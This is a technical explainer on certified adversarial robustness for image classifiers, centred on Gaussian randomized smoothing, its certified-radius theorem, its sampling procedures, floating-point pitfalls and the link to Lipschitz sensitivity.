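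Avrutskiy used noise only in training. The networks received 41-by-41-pixel images and returned nine coordinates that determine the position of a cube. He calculated vulnerability from the gradients, as the rate at which the relative error grows along the worst direction in image space. This measure applies to very small attacks, and he did not run larger ones.

A sensitivity attack changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer. As the noise level σ grew from 0.005 to 0.17, vulnerability to these attacks fell steadily, while the error on clean images rose. Vulnerability to all attacks together was lowest at σ = 0.095 and then increased, because heavy noise had made the network too insensitive. An attacker could alter the image as if the cube had moved, and the network's answer would change too little.

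The network's size also mattered. At σ = 0.055, Avrutskiy obtained these results, all in per cent:

| Weights in the network | Error on clean test images | Vulnerability to sensitivity attacks, training images | Vulnerability to sensitivity attacks, test images | Overall vulnerability, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 2.17 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| 4 million | 2.47 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
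| 12 million | 3.98 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 20 million | 4.91 | 8.2 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

The largest network, which also had more layers and slightly different training settings, was nearly twice as vulnerable to sensitivity attacks on test images as on training images. Avrutskiy attributes the gap to small regions around the training images where the network's output hardly changes. More capacity let the network fit the noisy training examples without becoming as stable elsewhere.

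Training with noise improved robustness but reduced accuracy. The network with 4 million weights had an error of 0.43 per cent on clean test images when trained without noise, and almost six times that when trained with noise at σ = 0.055. Directly penalising the gradient had similar effects, but its lowest overall vulnerability was 18 per cent, slightly worse than the best result with noise.

Both methods push the network to give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each image, even in directions where the correct answer changes. Avrutskiy could calculate how the image changes when the cube moves, so he instead trained the network to respond correctly to small changes. With 4 million weights, this reduced the error to 0.77 per cent and overall vulnerability to 14.0 per cent, both lower than with noise at σ = 0.055. This approach requires knowing precisely how the correct answer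 varies with the image, which engineers know for a rendered cube but seldom for ordinary photographs.

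## How prediction noise gives a certified radius

If the boundary between two classes is flat, we can calculate the distance to it from a classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise. A neural network's boundary may not be flat, so for a network this distance is only a guess. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a majority vote over noisy copies of the input replaces the single prediction, no l2 perturbation smaller than this distance can change the result, whatever the base model.

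### The theorem

For a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + e) = c), where e ~ N(0, σ²I).

Call this label A and its probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, B. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The theorem states that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ whose l2 length is less than

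R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, a 90 per cent vote gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64, and a 99 per cent vote gives 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A 99.9 per cent vote gives about 1.55, a smaller increase than the previous one.

With more than two classes, R also depends on the runner-up's share of the vote. If A has 60 per cent and no other label has more than 10 per cent, R is 0.38 at σ = 0.5. If all the other votes went to one label, R would be only 0.13. A leading label can have a positive radius even with less than half of the vote. For example, if it has 40 per cent and the runner-up has 20 per cent, R is 0.15 at the same σ.

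The theorem holds for any function f, even a discontinuous or random one. It also holds if p_A is a lower bound and p_B an upper bound on the corresponding true probabilities. Bounds are needed in practice because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

### Proof for two classes

An attack δ of length r shifts the distribution of noisy copies of the input from N(x, σ²I) to N(x + δ, σ²I). All we know about f is that it gives label A to a share p_A of the original copies. To prove that g keeps its label, we need the smallest share of the attacked copies that f could label A, given p_A.

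Start by comparing the two distributions at a point z. The density of attacked copies divided by the density of original copies is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies along the attack direction δ, and it grows with that distance. The attack therefore makes points far along δ more common and points on the other side rarer.

The worst f therefore gives label A to the points that become rarest, up to a total probability of p_A. These points form a half-space H, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

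H = {z : δ·(z − x) ≤ rσΦ⁻¹(p_A)}.

The noise component along δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so H contains exactly a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of the original input.

No region with the same probability p_A has a smaller share of the attacked copies than H. Any such region that differs from H leaves out part of H and includes a part outside it that was equally probable before the attack. The density ratio is higher everywhere outside H than inside, so the added part contains a larger share of the attacked copies than the missing part. This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

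What remains is the share of attacked copies that fall in H. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by r, or r/σ standard deviations, so the share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

It exceeds one half exactly when r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the shape of the region matters. Let x = 0 and σ = 0.5, and suppose that an attacker moves the input to 0.5. Each of these base classifiers gives label A to 90 per cent of the original copies:

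| Inputs that the base classifier labels A | Share of A at x = 0 | Share of A at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 0.64 | 90% | 61% |
| −0.82 ≤ z ≤ 0.82 | 90% | 74% |
| z ≥ −0.64 | 90% | 99% |

The theorem has to allow for the first row, since the vote at x = 0 cannot distinguish between the three.

With more than two classes, the worst case is when the region for B is a half-space in the direction of the attack. B's share grows from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), while A's share falls as before. The two shares are equal at r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the general formula for the certified radius.

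### Why nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes

The half-space argument also shows that the radius R is tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger one from p_A and p_B alone. For any attack longer than R, Cohen and colleagues take the worst-case classifier as the base model. It produces exactly these probabilities, but its smoothed version changes its label under that attack. Because this holds in every direction, the provable region is exactly an l2 ball, which is why Gaussian noise suits l2 attacks.

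When the base model is a two-class linear classifier that returns the sign of w·x + b, smoothing leaves every label unchanged, much as averaging over prediction noise leaves a linear regression unchanged. The certified radius is then the exact distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖.

For other models the true distance may be much larger than R. Suppose that a one-dimensional classifier returns B within 0.61 of zero and A everywhere else, and that σ = 1. At x = 0, A gets 54 per cent of the vote, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But B's share of the vote is largest at x = 0, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no attack can change its label. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the true one is infinite.

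They also attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 beyond each image's certified radius R. Among correctly classified and certified images, they found a successful attack within 1.5R for 17 per cent and within 2R for 53 per cent. For the images they attacked successfully, the true robust radius was therefore at most twice the certified one. The failed attacks are weaker evidence about the true radius, because a better attack might succeed more often. This one took only 20 steps and maximised an average loss instead of the vote for a wrong label.

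### Why the earlier radii were smaller

Lecuyer and colleagues and Li and colleagues started from the same votes, but summarised the difference between the two noise distributions before using them. At σ = 0.5 with two classes, the formulas give:

| Vote for the winning label | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |

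The differential-privacy argument bounds the difference between the two Gaussians with two constants, β and γ, such that the probability of any event at x is at most e^β times its probability at x + δ, plus γ. The same constants must work for every event, so the bound overstates the change for the events that decide the vote. The standard theorem behind the argument also requires β ≤ 1, which limits the radius when the vote is nearly unanimous.

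Rényi divergence summarizes the difference between the two Gaussians as one number. Many other pairs of distributions have the same divergence, and some of them could change the winning class when a shifted Gaussian could not. The proof has to allow for all of these pairs, so it certifies a smaller radius than the Gaussian noise supports. Cohen and colleagues avoid this loss by working with the Gaussian densities directly.

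(Anyone recomputing the middle column from their appendix should know that it misprints the last exponent in Li and colleagues' formula. The exponent should be 1/(1 − α), where α is the order of the divergence. As printed, the formula can give a positive radius for a tied vote.)

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling. They give one procedure for finding the smoothed classifier's label and another, which takes more computation, for certifying it.

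PREDICT runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of x and counts how often each label appears. It then tests whether the two leading labels could be equally likely. If a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven with probability at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and n = 100, the leading label needs at least 67 votes if all votes go to two labels. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

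Abstentions were fairly rare on ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25:

| Noisy copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Each prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. The larger number of copies raised accuracy by only four percentage points, because the smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at n = 100.

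CERTIFY has to find the winning label and also prove how large its vote is. It works in four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess at A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid at any sample size. The bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α = 0.001.
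4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies to avoid selection bias. If two labels were exactly tied, the leader among 100 copies would have about 54 votes on average by luck, so reusing those votes as evidence would overstate its lead. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. A label that isn't the true winner has at most half of the vote, so CERTIFY will almost always abstain.

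CERTIFY also sets p_B = 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one class. This makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when those votes are spread over several classes, but Cohen and colleagues found that one runner-up usually gets nearly all of them.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.63, compared with 0.64 for an exact p_A of 0.9. Sampling reduces the radius only slightly here, but the reduction is much larger when the vote is nearly unanimous, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1 and we cannot prove from a finite sample that p_A equals 1.

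If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is about 3.8σ, however robust the model is. More samples raise this ceiling slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

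Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, lowering the allowed failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the maximum certified radius only to 3.6σ.

On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that rate, the 500 ImageNet images they certified took about 15 hours.

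### What the certificate guarantees

With probability at least 99.9 per cent over its noise draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label and a radius within which g always predicts that label. Here g is the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes its vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee doesn't cover the base model, so an attacker may still easily change the base model's answer on a single image.

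The failure probability applies to each run of CERTIFY separately, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Someone who ran CERTIFY repeatedly on one image and kept the largest radius could no longer claim the stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for accuracy figures based on many certificates. Their formula lowers a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on 500 images to about 48 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

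At deployment, the received image may already have been attacked. The guarantee still helps because distance is symmetric. If CERTIFY returns a radius of 0.6 for the received image and the attacker could move the original by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes certificates in these terms and states that the attacker must not know the noise draws in advance.

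The certificate covers l2 changes only. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can produce a large l2 change, because there are so many pixels. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, it covers a third of one level. Moving an object slightly within the picture can also exceed the radius, even though a person would hardly notice.

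An attack inside the radius can still make PREDICT abstain on an image. The theorem guarantees that A keeps the largest share of the vote, but its lead may be tiny. For example, if σ = 0.5 and A gets 90 per cent of the vote, then R = 0.64, and an attack of length 0.6 can reduce A's share to as little as 53 per cent. The ideal smoothed classifier would still return A, but in that worst case PREDICT with 100 copies would abstain more than 99 per cent of the time. With 10,000 copies it would nearly always answer, so the attack's length would have to be even closer to R to make it abstain.

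Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the vote stays clear by some margin. In the two-class case, it follows from the proof that the top class keeps at least 80 per cent of the vote, rather than 50, within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)), or 0.22 in this example. Within that distance, 100 copies are nearly always enough for an answer. A system that has to keep giving answers under attack, as well as avoid wrong labels, should use the smaller radius.

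### When rounding breaks the proof

The proof treats inputs and noise as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. This can make a certified radius too large by much more than a rounding error.

Suppose a computer draws noise in multiples of 0.01, while inputs have three decimals. The third decimal is then always 0 in noisy copies of x = 0 and always 5 in noisy copies of x = 0.005. A base model that returns A when that digit is 0 and B when it is 5 gives a unanimous vote at both inputs. CERTIFY would return a radius of 3.8σ at x = 0, although a change of 0.005 flips the label. This couldn't happen with true Gaussian noise, because the two sets of copies would overlap almost completely.

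Real noise generators have a much finer grid, but the problem remains. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that receives false certificates because of how standard floating-point numbers behave. The paper also proposes a sound version of the procedure and compares its certificates with the ordinary ones. In the example above, rounding every noisy copy to two decimals before it reaches the model would remove the telltale digit, but a strict proof would still have to account for how rounding affects the probabilities.

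The same paper identifies another hidden assumption, that the base model behaves the same way on every call. A program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards would pass CERTIFY with a unanimous vote and later change its answer on the same image.

Rounding also affects certificates that involve no sampling. For example, a computer may round up the distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary, so that the certified radius includes points just across it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a systematic search that found such points for linear models and for a neural network checked by a well-known verification program. Some of these attacks succeeded only because the computer also understated their length, but attacks measured by their true length still worked, though less often. The paper proposes carrying a lower and an upper bound through every calculation,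 always rounding outwards, so that the reported radius is never too large.

These failures don't suggest that ordinary image classifiers have many false certificates, since the smoothing example applies only to a network that responds to the last digits of its inputs. They matter more if the base model comes from a supplier who might want to cheat on a certification test. The theorem's great advantage, that it requires no trust in the base model, depends on the arithmetic.

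### Certifying with fewer samples

The 100,000 passes through the network are the main obstacle to using certificates in practice. Some passes can be skipped without weakening the guarantee. If an engineer only needs to know whether the radius exceeds 0.5, a few hundred noisy copies may be enough when one class wins by a wide margin. Stopping early isn't valid with the Clopper–Pearson bound, because each repeated check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. An engineer who wants to stop early can instead use a confidence sequence, which is a bound that holds at every sample size at once.

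*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares several faster methods, including Voracek's 2024 method, which uses confidence sequences. Voracek's method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with nearly the same certified accuracy as ordinary sampling.

The paper's own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image instead of running it on noisy copies. It approximates the network near that image by a linear function, so Gaussian noise on the input becomes Gaussian noise on the network's score for each label, with some additional uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The method then draws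 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little compute, counts how often each label has the highest probability, and uses the counts as CERTIFY uses votes.

This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, it cut the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds. The paper also reports much higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without any training noise, and describes the certificates as statistically sound.

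That description is wrong because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on the network's real votes. The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, but not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and those votes.

The paper's results suggest that the difference is very large. At σ = 0.5, a certified radius of 1.0 requires the base model to label at least 97.7 per cent of noisy copies correctly. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports this radius for 75.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, using a network trained without noise. Ordinary sampling, which measures the votes directly, certified 0.0 per cent of images at that radius for networks trained without noise. Its accuracy at radius zero was 8.4 per cent, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. If three quarters of the images had vote shares as high as 97.7 per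 cent, sampling 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly have detected it.

The linear approximation is the most likely source of the problem. The derivation assumes that the noise vector is short, but at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 its length is about 28. The paper proves a bound on the error of the Laplace bridge, but this bound takes the Gaussian distribution of scores as given, so it doesn't cover the error from the linear step. The bound also assumes that the scores vary little under noise, contains a constant with no stated value, and isn't used to compute the radius. The paper points out that an earlier shortcut, in which a trained model predicts the vote counts, has no formal guarantee. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing has none either, because its full approximation error isn't bounded. Its radii therefore aren't certificates in the sense of the theorem, though the method may be useful for estimating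 robustness quickly.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also gives up the guarantee for individual images, but explicitly states a weaker one in its place. An engineer collects unlabelled clean images and runs the computationally intensive certificate on them. The engineer then chooses a test that needs less computation, for example whether the model's top score on a single noisy copy exceeds some threshold, and sets the threshold so that the test rarely accepts an image whose label an attack has changed. In the experiments, such errors were limited to 5 per cent of all future inputs.

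On ImageNet, for attacks of length up to 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies of each image certified 70 per cent of images, while 56 per cent passed the one-pass test. Ordinary smoothing used 50 passes to find the majority label and 1,950 for the certificate. The one-pass test replaced those 1,950 passes with one, which made the whole procedure about 39 times faster. Running the full certificate on images that failed the one-pass test raised the share to 72 per cent but reduced the speedup to 2.4 times.

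The 5 per cent limit is an average over images and possible calibration sets, so it can be exceeded for a particular set and is not guaranteed for any single image or class. It also holds only if the clean images behind future inputs are statistically similar to the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which photographs to submit, as well as how to alter them, could concentrate on the kinds of image for which the low-compute test fails. This strategy does not weaken the guarantee in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which holds separately for every input.

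## What a certified radius says about sensitivity

A classifier's label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary, then changes abruptly. A smoothed classifier chooses its label by vote share, which changes gradually with the input. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues amounts to a limit on how fast that share can change, so a certified radius can be compared with output sensitivity.

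### The Lipschitz form of the certificate

Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) = E[h(x + e)], with e ~ N(0, σ²I), be its Gaussian average. Salman, Yang and colleagues (*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, 2019) and Levine, Singla and Feizi (*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, 2019) proved that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so moving the input by a distance r changes it by at most r/σ.

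For example, if ĥ is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is 1.28. At σ = 0.5, moving the input by an l2 distance of 0.25 can lower Φ⁻¹(ĥ) by at most 0.5, to 0.78, so ĥ itself stays above 78 per cent.

The certified radius follows in a few lines. For each label c, let h_c be 1 where the base model returns c and 0 elsewhere, so that its average is the vote share p_c. An attack of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises the same quantity for any other label by at most r/σ. The gap between the winner and the runner-up therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, and A keeps its lead as long as

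r < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The Lipschitz form also covers averages of scores. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) uses the term "soft smoothing" for averaging a network's class probabilities instead of counting its labels. The same radius applies, but the Clopper–Pearson interval does not, since it works only for yes-or-no counts. Levine and colleagues apply the result to maps that score how much each pixel contributed to a decision, and certify that one pixel still ranks above another after an attack. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies it to a robustness score for the features a network extracts from its input.

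### Stein's identity

The average ĥ(x) is an integral of h(z) times the Gaussian density centred at x. Only the density depends on x, so the derivative falls on the density and h can be as jagged as it likes. Differentiating gives

∇ĥ(x) = E[e·h(x + e)]/σ²,

which is known as Stein's identity. (Salman and colleagues print the integral version with its sign reversed, which does not affect their results.)

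The slope of ĥ in a direction u of length 1 is E[(u·e)h(x + e)]/σ². If ĥ(x) = p, the slope is largest when h equals 1 exactly where u·e is largest, which is the half-space from the proof of the radius. Its maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the slope of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(ĥ)), so it cannot exceed 1/σ. Salman and colleagues use this argument to prove the Lipschitz result.

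Since φ is never larger than 1/√(2π), the slope of ĥ itself has a limit that holds everywhere:

‖∇ĥ(x)‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

Salman and colleagues also bound this gradient directly, but their bound is twice as large as necessary because they use only the fact that |h| is at most 1. Subtracting ½ from h leaves the gradient unchanged, because the noise has mean zero, and |h − ½| is at most ½, which halves the bound.

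One could certify a radius from the constant bound 0.4/σ alone, but for lopsided votes it would be much smaller. With two classes and σ = 0.5:

| Vote for the winning label | Steepest possible slope of the vote share | Radius from the constant bound | Radius from the Lipschitz form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

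When the vote is nearly unanimous, the vote share can change only slowly as the input moves, whatever the base model is. An attacker has to move the input some distance before the share can fall steeply, and the constant bound does not account for that distance.

Stein's identity can also be used to attack a smoothed model without computing gradients of the base model. The attacker draws noise vectors, multiplies each by the output it produces, and averages the results. Salman and colleagues tried this and found the attack quite weak, probably because the estimate varies too much. A rough calculation supports this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, each draw contributes a vector about 111 units long when the score is near 1. Averaging 128 draws still leaves a random error about 10 units long, while the true gradient is at most 0.8 units long.

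### A margin divided by a sensitivity

Smoothing is one of several ways to limit a classifier's sensitivity. Suppose that a network gives each label a score, and that the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L. If label A leads the runner-up B by F_A − F_B, no l2 attack shorter than

(F_A − F_B)/(√2·L)

can change the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built to have a known L, show that the radius of Cohen and colleagues has the same form. Its margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and its divisor is 2/σ.

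The certified radius depends as much on the divisor as on the margin. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

For a smoothed classifier, the divisor depends only on σ. If two base models are smoothed with the same σ, the one with the larger certified radius at an image has the more lopsided vote there. The radii do not determine which smoothed model has the smaller slope, because 1/σ is an upper bound and the actual slope may stay well below it.

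Salman and colleagues increased the vote margin by finding attacks on the smoothed classifier, adding Gaussian noise to the attacked images, and training the base model on the result. They left the certificate unchanged, so at any given σ the larger radii came from larger margins. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49 to 56 per cent on ImageNet and from 43 to 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training of the base model did noticeably worse because it does not train the model on noisy inputs.

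### Sensitivity when the output has no bounds

The outputs of a regression model need not lie between 0 and 1, but Stein's identity still applies if they have finite variance under the noise. Let g(x) = E[f(x + e)] be the smoothed model. Because the noise has mean zero, E[(u·e)f(x + e)] is the covariance of u·e and f(x + e). A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here are σ and sd(f(x + e)). Dividing by σ² gives

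‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ sd(f(x + e))/σ.

If the base model's outputs on noisy copies of an input have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has σ = 0.5, the smoothed prediction has a slope of at most 0.4 at that input. An engineer can estimate this limit from the same noisy copies used to compute the prediction. The limit applies only at that input, so a guarantee over some distance also requires bounding the outputs at neighbouring inputs.

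For votes, this bound is looser than the earlier one. When a class receives 90 per cent of the votes, the standard deviation of a single vote is 0.3, so this bound is 0.3/σ, compared with 0.18/σ for the earlier one.

The bound also connects the smoothed model's sensitivity to that of the base model. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of f(x + e) by σ² times the average squared slope of f over the noise. Together, the two bounds imply that the smoothed model's slope at x is at most the root mean square slope of the base model around x.

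### What smoothing does to linear models

Prediction noise does not change a linear regression, so its output sensitivity stays at ‖β‖. The bound just derived is exact in this case, since the outputs have standard deviation σ‖β‖ and dividing by σ gives ‖β‖. Adding more prediction noise spreads the outputs proportionally but does not reduce sensitivity, because only training noise shrinks the coefficients.

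The certified radius of a two-class linear classifier is also the same at every σ. If the classifier returns the sign of w·x + b, the noise shifts the score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the original label wins a share

p_A = Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖))

of the votes. Putting this into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) cancels σ and leaves |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the true distance to the boundary.

With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the distance from the point (1, 1) is 7/5 = 1.4. At σ = 0.5 the vote is 99.7 per cent, and at σ = 2 it is only 76 per cent, but both give R = 1.4. The vote share becomes less sensitive as σ grows, while the boundary stays where it is. (At σ = 0.25, CERTIFY's ceiling of 3.8σ would limit the reported radius to about 0.95.)

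Halving w to (1.5, 2) reduces the score's output sensitivity from 5 to 2.5. The score at (1, 1) also halves, from 7 to 3.5, so the distance to the boundary is still 1.4. Shrinking the coefficients this way limits how much an attack can change the score, but when b is zero, it leaves every label as easy to flip as before.

Training noise shrinks w but not the intercept b, so the boundary moves if b is not zero. With w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the radius at (1, 1) is 1. Halving w reduces it to 0.6 and increases the radius at (0, 0), on the other side of the boundary, from 0.4 to 0.8.

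Training noise can also rotate the decision boundary when the inputs have unequal variances. In an earlier example, it changed the score from 3x₁ + 4x₂ to 2.4x₁ + 2x₂, which reduced output sensitivity by more than a third. If the sign of the score is the label, the radius at (1, 0) increases from 0.60 to 0.77, but the radius at (0, 1) decreases from 0.80 to 0.64. Whether the noise makes a label harder to change therefore depends on the input.

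### The certificate and ε-sensitivity

The certificate plays no part in the theorem of Deng and colleagues about training noise.

Even in a linear model, a certified radius and ε-sensitivity can vary independently, so neither can be calculated from the other alone. Take a linear regression with unlimited data, inputs of equal variance, and a user who acts only on whether the prediction is positive. The radius at x is |β·x|/‖β‖. Doubling the standard deviation of the label noise quadruples the ε-sensitivity for small attacks, but β doesn't change, so every radius stays the same. Adding a constant to every label moves the boundary and changes the radii without affecting the residuals, and therefore without affecting the ε-sensitivity.

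Lengthening β raises output sensitivity but changes neither the radii nor the ε-sensitivity for small attacks.

Prediction noise also has no effect on ε-sensitivity in this model, because smoothing returns the same linear function and the penalty from adversarial training is therefore the same at every σ. The certificate cannot explain any effect that training noise has on ε-sensitivity.

Salman and colleagues measured something related to ε-sensitivity in smoothed networks. As they increased the radius of the attacks used in training from 0.25 to 2.0, certified accuracy fell at small radii and rose at large ones. Like ε-sensitivity, the drop at small radii shows adversarial training making performance worse, but it is a drop in the share of images classified correctly within a given radius, not a rise in loss on clean data.

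### Using the base model's own smoothness

Cohen and colleagues' radius is calculated for the worst case, in which the base model jumps from one label to another at a sharp boundary. This cannot happen if the base model's scores change gradually. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* that a smaller Lipschitz constant in the base model gives a smoother average and a larger radius.

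Delattre and colleagues worked out the improvement in their 2023 paper. Let a score between 0 and 1 have Lipschitz constant L. The worst case is now a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 at slope L over a distance of 1/L. Smoothing averages the slope, so the slope at the middle of the ramp is L times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp:

L·erf(1/(2√2·Lσ)),

where erf is the error function. This is below both L and 0.4/σ, the limits that apply to the base model and to smoothing separately. The gain is greatest when those two limits are equal. The combined limit is then 21 per cent lower than either, which makes the certified radius about 26 per cent larger.

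They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network built to have L = 1, choosing σ ≈ 0.56 so that the two separate limits matched. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Certificate | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 52.8 | 38.1 | 0.33 |
| Lipschitz constant alone | 53.0 | 38.3 | 0.49 |
| Both | 56.6 | 43.8 | 0.42 |

The average radius was larger with the Lipschitz constant alone, which needs no sampling and so no allowance for sampling error. All three rows use a constant limit on the slope of the averaged score, so the table does not compare the combined method with the radius of Cohen and colleagues, which benefits from lopsided votes.

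The variance of the scores also matters because it determines how many noisy copies an engineer needs. Suppose a network's score for a label stays very close to 0.5 on every noisy copy, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. The average score is easy to estimate, but converting each score to a vote gives zeros and ones with the largest possible variance. However, votes usually produce a larger margin than scores do.

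Delattre and colleagues therefore convert each network output to probabilities in several ways, from soft scores to nearly all-or-nothing votes, and keep the one that gives the largest certified margin after allowing for sampling error. They compared this method with a strong smoothed classifier that removes noise from the image before labelling it. Certified accuracy rose from 58.3 to 60.2 per cent at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and from 51.6 to 53.9 per cent at radius 1.0 on ImageNet.

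These gains need some caution because the algorithm as written picks the best of several bounds computed from the same noise draws, without reducing the failure probability allowed for each one. This makes the chosen bound more likely to be too high. The algorithm also chooses a conversion separately for each image, so it may choose a different one for an attacked image, and the certificate for the original choice does not cover the new one.

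### Local sensitivity

A network's slope near a particular image may be far smaller than any limit that holds everywhere. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, estimated it by searching for the steepest change within 0.15 of each image. They compared this with a standard upper bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. They did this for an ordinary network, ResNet-110, and for LiResNet, which is designed to keep the upper bound small:

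| Standard deviation of training noise | ResNet-110, local estimate | ResNet-110, upper bound | LiResNet, local estimate | LiResNet, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 22 | 37 |
| 0.12 | 27 | 1 × 10¹² | 11 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 3 × 10¹² | 7.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 1 × 10¹¹ | not reported | not reported |

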